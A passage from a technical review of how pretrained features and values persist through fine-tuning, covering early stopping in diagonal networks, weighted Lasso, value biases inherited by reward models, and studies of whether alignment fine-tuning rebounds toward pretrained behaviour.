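The missing feature has a pull of 1 and its q must move from 0 to 1, which takes one unit of time. The wrongly signed feature has the same pull, but its q must move from −1 to 1, so it takes two units. The new irrelevant feature has a pull of 0.05 and takes twenty.

Any stop between τ = 2 and τ = 20 includes every useful feature and excludes the new irrelevant one. But the first inherited false feature is active at every stop. Its noise happens to match its pretrained sign, so the first refit gives it a small positive weight, and nothing later removes it. The noise on the second inherited false feature is opposite to its pretrained sign, so the first refit turns that feature off.

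The feature that remains has a weight of 0.05, whether its pretrained weight was 1 or 100, so the model's reliance on it is only as large as the noise. In the linear model, by contrast, stopping early can leave most of a wrong pretrained weight in place.

The drop to 0.05 is immediate only in the limit. With μ = 0.0001, the equation for dβ/dt shows that an inherited weight of 1 would still be about 0.08 at τ = 2. By then the new irrelevant feature would have a weight of only about 0.0001. Unlike a linear model with equal curvature in every direction, the network can therefore correct an inherited weight without fitting much noise in features it has not used before.

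### Without noise, convergence removes them

If the labels contain no noise, fine-tuning can simply run to convergence. Declèves and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final weights approach β* as μ shrinks, provided that

n ≥ C(s + f₀ + m log d + log(1/δ)),

where C is a constant. All inherited false features then end with a weight of zero, although the penalty never charged for them.

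Enough training examples remove these features by making β* the lowest-penalty set of weights that fits the labels. Any other set that fits must equal β* + h, where h is a change that affects no prediction on the training examples. With enough examples, the columns of the true and inherited features are linearly independent, so h must also use features outside both supports, which increases the penalty. The proof shows that this increase always exceeds any reduction h could produce on the m missing or wrongly signed features.

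A linear model trained from the same starting point to fit the examples exactly would keep its inherited error in every direction the examples don't cover. The diagonal network can recover the exact answer because its penalty favours solutions with few new features.

### With noise, even an ideal stop may keep them

With noisy labels, β* no longer fits the training data exactly, and training to convergence fits the noise. In the worked example, all six features are eventually active. Declèves and colleagues therefore consider an ideal rule that stops the first time every true feature is active. It is impractical because it requires knowing the true features, but it shows how much well-timed stopping could achieve.

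Their theorem assumes that the non-zero entries of β* lie within a fixed factor of one another and that the noise is not too large compared with them. It then requires

n ≥ C(s + f₀ + m² + m·f₀ + m log(d/δ)).

Here C depends on how much the true weights differ in size. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ideal stop then includes every true feature and no new irrelevant one. Any other active feature must be an inherited false one. The distance between the learned weights and β* is at most a constant times

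σ√((s + f₀ + log(2/δ))/n).

The proof follows the same steps as the worked example. The first refit turns off features with the wrong sign, correctly inherited ones stay active, and every remaining true feature reaches its boundary before any new irrelevant feature does. With enough data, the pull on a true feature is much stronger than the noise, so the true feature gets there first even when q has to move twice as far.

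The theorem allows inherited false features to remain but does not prove that they always do. Declèves and colleagues state that a larger sample cannot in general remove this exception. The worked example suggests why. Noise is equally likely to agree or disagree with the pretrained sign, so each inherited false feature has an even chance of staying active after the first refit. The chance that all ten turn off is 1 in 1,024, however large n is. Increasing n from 400 to 40,000 reduces the typical leftover weight from 0.05 to 0.005, but about half of the features still remain.

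This is a failure for someone who needs a clean list of relevant features, but it does little harm to predictions as long as f₀ is small compared with n. In the example, deleting every weight below 0.2 after stopping would remove the leftover feature without affecting the useful ones. This pruning is a separate step from early stopping, and it works only if the true weights are clearly larger than the noise.

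### A stopping rule that does not need the answer

Declèves and colleagues also give a rule that does not require knowing the true features. Whenever a new feature is about to enter, the rule compares the pull on it with the largest pull that noise could plausibly produce:

G = (‖r‖/√n) · √(2 log(2N · 2ᵐ · 3^f₀ / η)).

Here r lists the model's current errors on the training labels, N is the number of inactive features outside the pretrained support, and η is the accepted chance of a mistake. The factor 2ᵐ · 3^f₀ accounts for every combination of active features and signs that might occur along the path. Training continues if the pull exceeds G and otherwise stops.

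In the six-feature example with η = 0.1, the threshold G is about 0.33 when the missing useful feature is about to enter. The pull on that feature is 1, which is above the threshold, so training continues. When the new irrelevant feature is about to enter, its pull is 0.05 and G is about 0.18, so training stops. The ideal rule gives the same result, and Declèves and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability under essentially the same conditions.

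The rule never tests inherited features. An inherited feature that has been turned off may have a q just short of the boundary, so it can return at once even if the pull on it is only noise. Stopping on such a return could end training before the network has found the missing features. Exempting inherited features avoids this problem but prevents the rule from detecting inherited false features.

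The formula still contains m and f₀, which a practitioner would not know. An upper bound B on their sum can replace them, but the number of examples required then includes a term m·B. The only bound always available is d, the total number of features. With 10,000 features and five to find, using d would require on the order of 50,000 examples, so the rule is practical only for someone who already knows roughly how many pretrained features are wrong.

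### Weighted Lasso removes what early stopping leaves

The Lasso is a standard method for sparse regression that adds a penalty proportional to |β| to the loss. The weighted version charges less for features in the pretrained support:

loss + λ(sum of |β| outside the pretrained support + (1/α) · sum of |β| inside it),

where α is at least 1 and λ now sets the strength of the penalty. Because the charge on inherited features is smaller but not zero, the method can still remove them.

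In the worked example, set λ = 0.2 and α = 1.25, which gives inherited features a penalty of 0.16. With orthogonal columns, the Lasso moves each b towards zero by its penalty and stops at zero. The weights of both inherited false features, 0.05 and −0.05, therefore become exactly zero, as does the weight of the new irrelevant feature. The useful weights shrink to 0.8 or 0.84, but refitting the selected features by least squares would undo this shrinkage.

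Weighted Lasso recovers the true support exactly, with high probability, under suitable conditions on the sample size and signal strength. It ignores the pretrained signs, so it treats a feature with the wrong sign like any other inherited feature. Declèves and colleagues recommend a value of α that depends only on the size of the pretrained support, the total number of features and the accepted failure probability. With 1,000 features, 20 of them inherited, and a failure probability of 5%, α is about 1.24, a mild discount that is still enough to benefit from pretraining.

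The number of examples each method needs depends mainly on how many true features are missing.

| Method | 5 of 50 true features missing | 20 of 50 true features missing | Inherited false features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to convergence, no noise | 106 | 244 | Removed |
| Early-stopped fine-tuning, noise | 181 | 844 | May remain |
| Weighted Lasso, noise | 226 | 295 | Removed |

*Calculated from the bounds of Declèves and colleagues for 10,000 features, 10 inherited false features and no wrong signs. The figures leave out constants and the accepted failure probability, so they show how the requirements grow and not how many examples to collect.*

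Without any pretrained features, the first figure would be about 510, so pretraining greatly reduces the data needed even when some of the pretrained features are irrelevant. The large figure for early stopping comes mostly from the term m², which is 400 when 20 features are missing. Declèves and colleagues suspect that this term and m·f₀ come from their proof method and are not real requirements.

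### The experiments do not test the false features

The paper's synthetic experiments support the claims about new features. In one experiment with 32 features and 220 examples, the network had inherited two of the six true features and added the other four first. The pull on the next feature was 0.0068, below the threshold of 0.0138, so the rule stopped training before the first irrelevant feature entered.

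Another experiment, with 300 features (40 of them true) and 220 training examples, followed the path far past the best stopping point. The test loss was lowest after 33 steps. By the end of the run it was more than 2,000 times higher, and 297 of the 300 features were active. With 28 true features to find, m² alone is 784, well above the number of training examples. The low test loss at step 33 is therefore some evidence that early stopping can work with less data than the bound requires, although the reported results don't include whether the network had found exactly the right features.

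The third experiment compared the stopping rule with weighted Lasso over 200 trials for each number of missing features. Early-stopped fine-tuning usually recovered the exact support when few true features were missing, but its success rate fell sharply as more were missing, while weighted Lasso's fell more gradually. The experiment set the Lasso penalty to a theoretical value, so it does not show how the methods would compare after tuning.

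The first and third experiments had no inherited false features, and the description of the second does not give f₀. The claim that such features can remain even when training stops at the best possible time therefore rests on the mathematics. An experiment that varied f₀ and reported the number of surviving features and their weights would show how much these features matter in practice.

### Resetting the predictor before fine-tuning

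Declèves and colleagues start fine-tuning with the pretrained model's predictions intact. Two earlier theories reset the predictor to zero but keep the first layer from pretraining. The reset is closer to giving an image network a new output layer, whereas a fine-tuned language model usually keeps its old one.

Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, use a diagonal network with separate positive and negative paths for each feature. After pretraining, they set the second-layer weights to a constant γ and balance the two paths so that their outputs cancel. If A is the absolute size of a feature's pretrained weight, the resulting penalty on its new weight β has two simple limits:

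- When A is large compared with β, the penalty is close to β²/A.
- When A and γ are small compared with β, the penalty is close to a constant times |β|.

Reusing large pretrained features therefore incurs little penalty, while the penalty on new features is large enough that the network adds few of them. The penalty no longer depends on the sign of the weight. With A = 1, it is about 0.25 for a new weight of 0.5 or −0.5, whereas in the model of Declèves and colleagues it is 0 or 1, depending on the sign.

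Resetting the predictor doesn't solve the problem of inherited false features. In the worked example, the pretrained first-layer weights would let both false features grow quickly. If γ is very small, they would reach 0.05 and −0.05 before the missing useful feature had grown much. Early stopping would then leave both false features active instead of one.

The scale of the weights can help more. Lippl and Lindsey describe the penalty with two numbers. The first, the ℓ-order, is 1 for |β| and 2 for β², and a lower value means a stronger preference for sparse solutions. The second measures how the penalty depends on pretraining, and is 0 if the pretrained size is irrelevant and −1 if the penalty is inversely proportional to it. In their models the two numbers always add up to 1, so a stronger preference for sparse solutions means a weaker preference for pretrained features.

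In a range between the extremes, called nested feature selection, the network is biased toward pretrained features but uses only some of them. A network needs this bias to drop inherited false features. Multiplying all the weights by a factor below 1 after pretraining can move a network into this range. In simulations where the new task used only some of 40 pretrained features, this rescaling reduced the number of examples the diagonal networks needed.

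Lippl and Lindsey also tried rescaling weights on real images. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart. Shrinking the weights between pretraining and fine-tuning improved accuracy, and the fine-tuned activations occupied fewer dimensions, nearly all of them inherited. A vision transformer already behaved this way without rescaling, and both shrinking and enlarging its weights lowered accuracy, so no single scaling factor works for every architecture.

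In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) show that the relative scale of the two layers before pretraining also matters. They reset the predictor too, and note that the network would otherwise favour features with their pretrained signs. They describe four regimes.

| Scale of the layers | Limiting penalty | Effect on pretrained features |
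|---|---|---|
| Second layer starts much larger than the first, then resets to near zero | \|β\| | No preference for them |
| First layer starts larger than the second, both very small | β²/A | Strong reuse, no preference for using few |
| Very large starting weights or a very large reset value | β² | No preference for them |
| Intermediate | Between these | Some reuse, with a preference for using few |

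*Regimes described by Anguita and colleagues. A is the absolute size of the pretrained weight.*

The relative scale of the two layers matters because resetting the second layer removes whatever pretraining stored there. Fine-tuning mostly reuses the pretrained features if the first layer was larger, because they remain strong. If the second layer was larger, the remaining first-layer weights are small, and the network has to learn its features again.

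Anguita and colleagues came close to testing inherited false features. They pretrained networks on a task that used 10% of all features. The new task used either all of those features or only a tenth of them, which made the other nine tenths irrelevant. Starting with a relatively smaller first-layer scale reduced accuracy in the first case but improved it in the second. The networks trained until they fitted noiseless data exactly, so the improvement came from the choice of layer scales, not from early stopping.

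They found a similar benefit when they pretrained ResNets with smaller early layers and then fine-tuned them on two CIFAR-100 classes, but the different scales did not always rank in the same order. The experiment also did not control how many pretrained features the new task needed, so it can't show that the improvement came from dropping irrelevant features.

### How far the theorems reach

The theorems of Declèves and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs, which excludes two common kinds of unwanted feature. One is a cue that never appears in the fine-tuning data, such as Salman and colleagues' yellow square. Its weight keeps its full pretrained value, as in a linear model, because the immediate drop to noise size happens only if the feature varies in the fine-tuning data.

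The other is a cue that is correlated with a useful feature, as backgrounds are with birds in Waterbirds. Suppose a useful feature is missing from the pretrained support and an inherited false feature has a correlation of 0.8 with it. With columns of length 1, a correct weight of 1 and no noise, the first refit gives the false feature a weight of 0.8, because it stands in for the useful one. The pull on the useful feature falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the useful feature enters at τ = 2.8 instead of τ = 1. The weight on the false feature falls to zero only at that point. A model stopped earlier would rely almost entirely on the wrong feature. The theorems don't cover this case, which Declèves and colleagues leave for future work.

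The noisy-recovery theorems also describe the limit in which the imbalance μ vanishes. It is an open question how closely training follows this path at a realistic μ. λ grows only with the logarithm of 1/μ, so reducing μ from 0.0001 to 0.00000001 just doubles λ. The limit may therefore be a rough approximation even when μ is small.

Diagonal networks are also far simpler than the models people fine-tune. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends the stepwise description to diagonal networks with more than two layers, but only for starting weights close to zero. Even a deep diagonal network keeps every feature on its own path, so the weights directly show the pretrained support. Unlike in an ordinary network, a component therefore cannot stay active while its function changes.

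## How inherited behaviour changes over a training run

Theories of early stopping give the size of an inherited weight at every point in training, but most experiments on real models compare only the first and last checkpoints. Someone choosing when to stop needs to know what happens in between. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tracked an inherited difference in values through a training run, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

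### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score for the answer. Developers use these scores in place of human ratings when they train a language model with reinforcement learning. They usually build the reward model by fine-tuning an existing language model on preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Training raises

σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

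where r is the score and σ turns the difference into an estimated probability that raters prefer the chosen answer. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Researchers can test which values a reward model rewards by having it score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, Christian and several of the same colleagues used this method to compare two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The model built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the model built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

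The 2026 study by Christian and colleagues tested ten leading open reward models with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. It took its words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing.

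Both groups favoured communion words over agency words on average, but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly. The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models. This difference may also reflect model size, because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and none of the six Llama-based models has more than 8 billion.

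### The same difference before preference training

If the difference came from the base models, it should be visible before reward-model training. Christian and colleagues ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by the probability that each model, a Gemma with 2 billion parameters and a Llama with 3 billion, gave them as answers. They found the same difference in the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions.

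They also compared the models over their whole shared vocabulary. If p is a token's probability in one model and q its probability in another, then log q − log p behaves like a reward, in the sense that training the first model on it would produce the second. But this difference can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever output, so they multiplied it by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p).

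For example, a token with a probability of 50% in Gemma and 10% in Llama scores −0.48. A token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a much larger log difference, but its score is almost zero.

Christian and colleagues applied this score to 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In every pairing, "Freedom" scored further towards Llama than "Love" did, and the gap generally grew with model size. Size differences among the ten reward models therefore can't explain the whole pattern. However, only the test with 82 nouns includes pretrained models, and it covers one model from each family.

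### A gap that narrows and then stops

For the training experiment, Christian and colleagues built reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of the two small models. Both runs used LoRA with identical settings and made two passes over the same set of about 77,000 preference pairs, which took 9,578 steps.

The gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the first four. The rankings of agency and communion words stabilised about a third of the way through training. Between the first checkpoint and the last, the Gemma model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy".

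Training was still changing other rankings when the gap stopped narrowing. At step 4,000, the Llama model's ranking of all tokens had a Kendall correlation of about 0.75 with its final ranking, so roughly one pair of tokens in eight was not yet in its final order. The plateau therefore seems specific to these values rather than a sign that the model had stopped learning.

The curve is limited evidence because it comes from one prompt and one run per base model. The first checkpoint was taken after training on 16,000 preference pairs, so the curve doesn't show any faster change before that.

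The training loss suggests two reasons for a plateau, although Christian and colleagues tested neither. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features. Each preference pair then changes the weights in proportion to

(1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) · (features of chosen − features of rejected).

If the two answers express communion equally, the second factor is zero for that feature, so the pair does not change the feature's weight. If they differ, the first factor still shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly, from 0.5 when the scores are equal to 0.018 when the preferred answer scores 4 higher. An inherited preference can therefore survive because few pairs contradict it, or because the model already ranks the pairs that do correctly for other reasons.

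### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues repeated the training with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the number of pairs grew, and mitigating it took about 100,000 pairs. The source of the pairs mattered little. Each run went through its data twice, so the largest run also had about eight times as many updates as the smallest. But the plateau in the first experiment suggests that more updates on the same pairs would not have been enough.

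A reward model built on a 3-billion-parameter model from Qwen, a third family of base models, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's did. This preference did not weaken during training and may have grown, and the gap between it and the other models' preferences remained after about 100,000 pairs.

A large gap between Llama and Gemma also remained in reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues point out that the group's modified loss, which preserves the model's ability to generate text, may also preserve inherited values. A large dataset therefore doesn't guarantee convergence, but training on 630,000 pairs with an ordinary loss might not leave the same gap.

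The controlled experiments used only models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, two dimensions of value and one-word answers. They also used LoRA, which usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning on a single task, so training all the weights might have narrowed the gap further. Because the runs started from instruction-tuned models, part of the gap could come from the developers' own fine-tuning, although a similar split exists in the pretrained versions.

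### Other records of values during training

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, also found lasting differences between model families. They gave each language model situations in which one person asks another's opinion of a cake, a poem or a presentation, along with the true opinion as one to five stars. The model chose a reply from eight options, such as "not amazing".

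The researchers then fitted a psychological model of polite speech to these replies. The model treats each reply as a compromise between three goals: being informative, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between honesty and kindness. The fit gives a weight for each goal and a number φ for the balance the speaker tries to project, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information.

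Murthy and colleagues tracked these numbers in instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models through eight training runs, one for each combination of two base models, two preference datasets and two training methods. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training. The dataset affected the outcome, but Qwen kept a higher weight on being informative than Llama for every pairing of dataset and method. Christian and colleagues describe this as a gap that narrows without closing. Murthy and colleagues report early shifts and a lack of convergence, but do not claim that the gap narrowed.

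The exception was PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses a reward model, where φ ended near 0.7 in all four runs. With direct preference optimization, φ ended near 1 for Qwen and lower for Llama. The PPO runs all used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which may be why they ended at similar values. ArmoRM is built on Llama and is one of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues examined, so the similarity doesn't mean that training removed the influence of a base model.

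Fine-tuning can also set some values quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. At regular checkpoints, they asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and another language model classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. They define drift magnitude as the change in a stance's average probability between two checkpoints, and drift time as the fraction of training before that probability comes close to its highest or lowest level.

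Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of conversations with an earlier chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and most of the change took only 9% of the run. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. WildChat contains many neutral answers for the model to copy, whereas a preference pair affects a reward model's values only if its two answers differ in those values.

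Results from the next stage, preference training, support this explanation. Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference data usually changed the models' stances much less than supervised fine-tuning had, and that the chosen and rejected answers expressed very similar stances. Synthetic pairs with clearly different stances changed the models' values more. However, one method raised support for climate action by 0.27 even with standard data.

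### Does further training pull a model back?

A value changed by fine-tuning may later revert. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. The paper uses "resistance" for the tendency to keep that behaviour and "rebound" for a fast return to it after fine-tuning in the opposite direction.

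Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. In their theory, a model is fitted to a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and a little new data. As the new data grows, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens faster than its fit to the pretraining data, by a factor proportional to the size of the pretraining set relative to the alignment set. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger, the fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of 1,000 times faster. They compare this to two springs in series, in which the softer one stretches more.

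However, the theorem describes a model that fits all three datasets at once. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model trains only on the new data, and the earlier datasets affect it only through its starting weights. The theorem also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which the researchers name as its main limitation.

To test resistance to fine-tuning, Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints of a fine-tuning run and had each one answer new prompts. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. This is weak evidence of a pull back toward earlier behaviour, because the earlier checkpoint's answers may be easier to predict.

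In a test of rebound, models were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. Models that had received more of the positive or safe data lost their gains faster at first, then more slowly. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

The second dataset directly taught the opposite behaviour, so these models did not drift back on their own. The linear model can explain why scores fell faster from a higher start without any extra pull toward the original behaviour, because a weight twice as far from its target moves twice as fast. But the models with more positive training also ended up with lower scores after the negative data, which the linear model can't explain, because two curves approaching the same target never cross.

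Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different account. They split the effect of a supervised update into a driving force, which depends on the fine-tuning data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current outputs. In the simplest case, where training on one token does not affect the others and the two kinds of answer use different tokens, the rebound force is

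−S·A + (1 − S)·B.

S is the probability of an aligned answer. A and B measure how narrow the aligned and misaligned answers are, respectively, and each equals 1 if the model always chooses the same token. With S = 0.9 and A = B = 0.5, the force is −0.4. With S = 0.1 and the same A and B, it is +0.4, so misaligned models rebound too. If all aligned answers follow one template, so that A = 1, the force at S = 0.9 strengthens to −0.85.

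The pretrained model does not appear in this formula. When A and B are equal, the force disappears at S = 0.5, whatever the base model did. The rebound and driving forces add up to the ordinary gradient, which depends on the difference between the fine-tuning data and the model's current outputs, so they cancel exactly when the data match the outputs. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, a 2026 paper that adopts the elastic account, links reversal mainly to examples that the aligned model predicts badly. Those examples would cause large updates with or without a pull towards pretraining.

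In experiments by Huang and colleagues, models returned quickly to their baseline whether fine-tuning had made them safer or more misaligned. A few steps on harmless data removed most of the misalignment that earlier fine-tuning had caused. Models that had learned safety from narrower data also lost it faster, even when the second dataset was Alpaca, which does not target safety. This result answers part of the objection to the experiments of Ji and colleagues. However, Huang and colleagues had already used Alpaca to teach the base models to follow instructions, so they were partly retraining the models on familiar data.

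A model that has returned to baseline behaviour can still differ from the original model. Huang and colleagues trained models towards a behaviour, trained them away from it until they scored close to the baseline, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the behaviour came back. This held for safety, misalignment and the tone of film reviews. As with the plot twists that Jain and colleagues revived, the earlier training had a lasting effect that couldn't be seen in how often the behaviour occurred. A pull towards pretraining can't explain this effect, because models with the same baseline score would then relearn at the same speed. The evidence covers only supervised fine-tuning with limited data, and the researchers did not measure the two forces directly.

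### When stopping early keeps a feature suppressed

Early stopping can help if a developer has already suppressed the unwanted feature. Fel and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network that relies on such a feature. Removing the feature's direction from the hidden layer, and keeping it removed as training continues, immediately reduces this reliance to zero. But the feature still helps predict the training labels, so training starts to rebuild the reliance along another direction from the first step, and it has fully returned by convergence.

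How much a shorter run can preserve depends on the correlation ρ between the unwanted feature and the useful ones. If ρ is high, the useful features can stand in for the missing one and recover most of the lost accuracy. In a simplified version where both kinds of feature learn at the same speed μ, the share of the original reliance that has returned by time t is

1 − ½(e^(−μ(1+ρ)t) + e^(−μ(1−ρ)t)).

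The first exponential fades quickly and the second slowly. Two strongly correlated features nearly always vary together, so the training data determine their combined weight much more precisely than how it is split between them. In the fast phase, training restores the combined weight and gives about half to each feature. In the slow phase, training moves the useful feature's extra weight back to the unwanted one.

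Fel and colleagues place the best stopping time at the point where the useful feature's extra weight peaks.

| Correlation ρ | Reliance returned at that time | Lost performance still missing | Reliance at equal performance if ρ were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 11% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 58% | 6% | 75% |
| 0.95 | 53% | 2% | 86% |

*Calculated from the formulas of Fel and colleagues. Lost performance is the rise in loss that the suppression caused.*

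At a correlation of 0.95, stopping at this time keeps nearly half of the reduction in reliance and leaves only 2% of the lost performance unrecovered. Without correlation, early stopping gains nothing, because the model can recover performance only by rebuilding the unwanted feature.

The suppression, not early stopping, causes the reduction. Early stopping keeps the network near its starting point, which in this case, unlike in ordinary fine-tuning, does not rely on the unwanted feature.

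Early stopping usually ends training when held-out loss stops improving. The loss keeps falling throughout the slow phase, so this rule would let the feature return unless the last improvements were too small to detect. This result comes from a toy model with squared loss. Simulations with the loss used for classification show the same two phases, but their timing in a large network is unknown.

### Choosing a checkpoint

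| Course of the inherited reliance | Example | Checkpoint with the least reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decay | A wrong weight in a linear model, when the data contradict it | The last |
| Plateau | The value gap between Llama and Gemma | Any after the curve levels off |
| Fall and return | A suppressed feature that still predicts the labels | An early one |

If the inherited bias decays steadily, the developer has to balance the remaining bias against overfitting, and the best choice is often the latest checkpoint whose held-out performance is still acceptable. If the bias plateaus, training longer on the same data brings little further benefit, and changing the data or the base model is more likely to help. There may be no checkpoint free of inherited false features, since in the diagonal networks studied by Declèves and colleagues some can stay active even at the ideal stopping time.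 If the bias falls and then returns, someone who saves only the final checkpoint will miss the reduction.

Developers can't distinguish steady decay from a plateau with only two measurements. Suppose a bias falls from 1 to 0.6 between the first two checkpoints. If it is decaying towards zero, the next values will be 0.36 and 0.22. If it is levelling off at one third, they will be 0.44 and 0.38. Developers need several checkpoints, and the early ones should be close together. The fastest changes in the reward models and the politeness experiments came near the start, and the cue-following that Gupta and colleagues studied appeared in chat format within 50 updates.

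At each checkpoint, researchers also need to measure how much the model relies on an unwanted cue, using examples where the cue points to a wrong answer. For values, they can use a fixed set of questions and summarise the resulting curves by drift magnitude and drift time. Overall scores are a poor substitute for these measurements, since the reward models in the study by Christian and colleagues performed similarly on a standard benchmark but ranked values differently.

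A curve from one model also can't show whether a preference was inherited or learned from the fine-tuning data. If training several base models on identical data is too expensive, a developer can at least run the same tests on the base model.

A behaviour that scores low may still return quickly. A developer can check by retraining a copy of the checkpoint alongside a matched control, as Jain and colleagues did with the plot twists.
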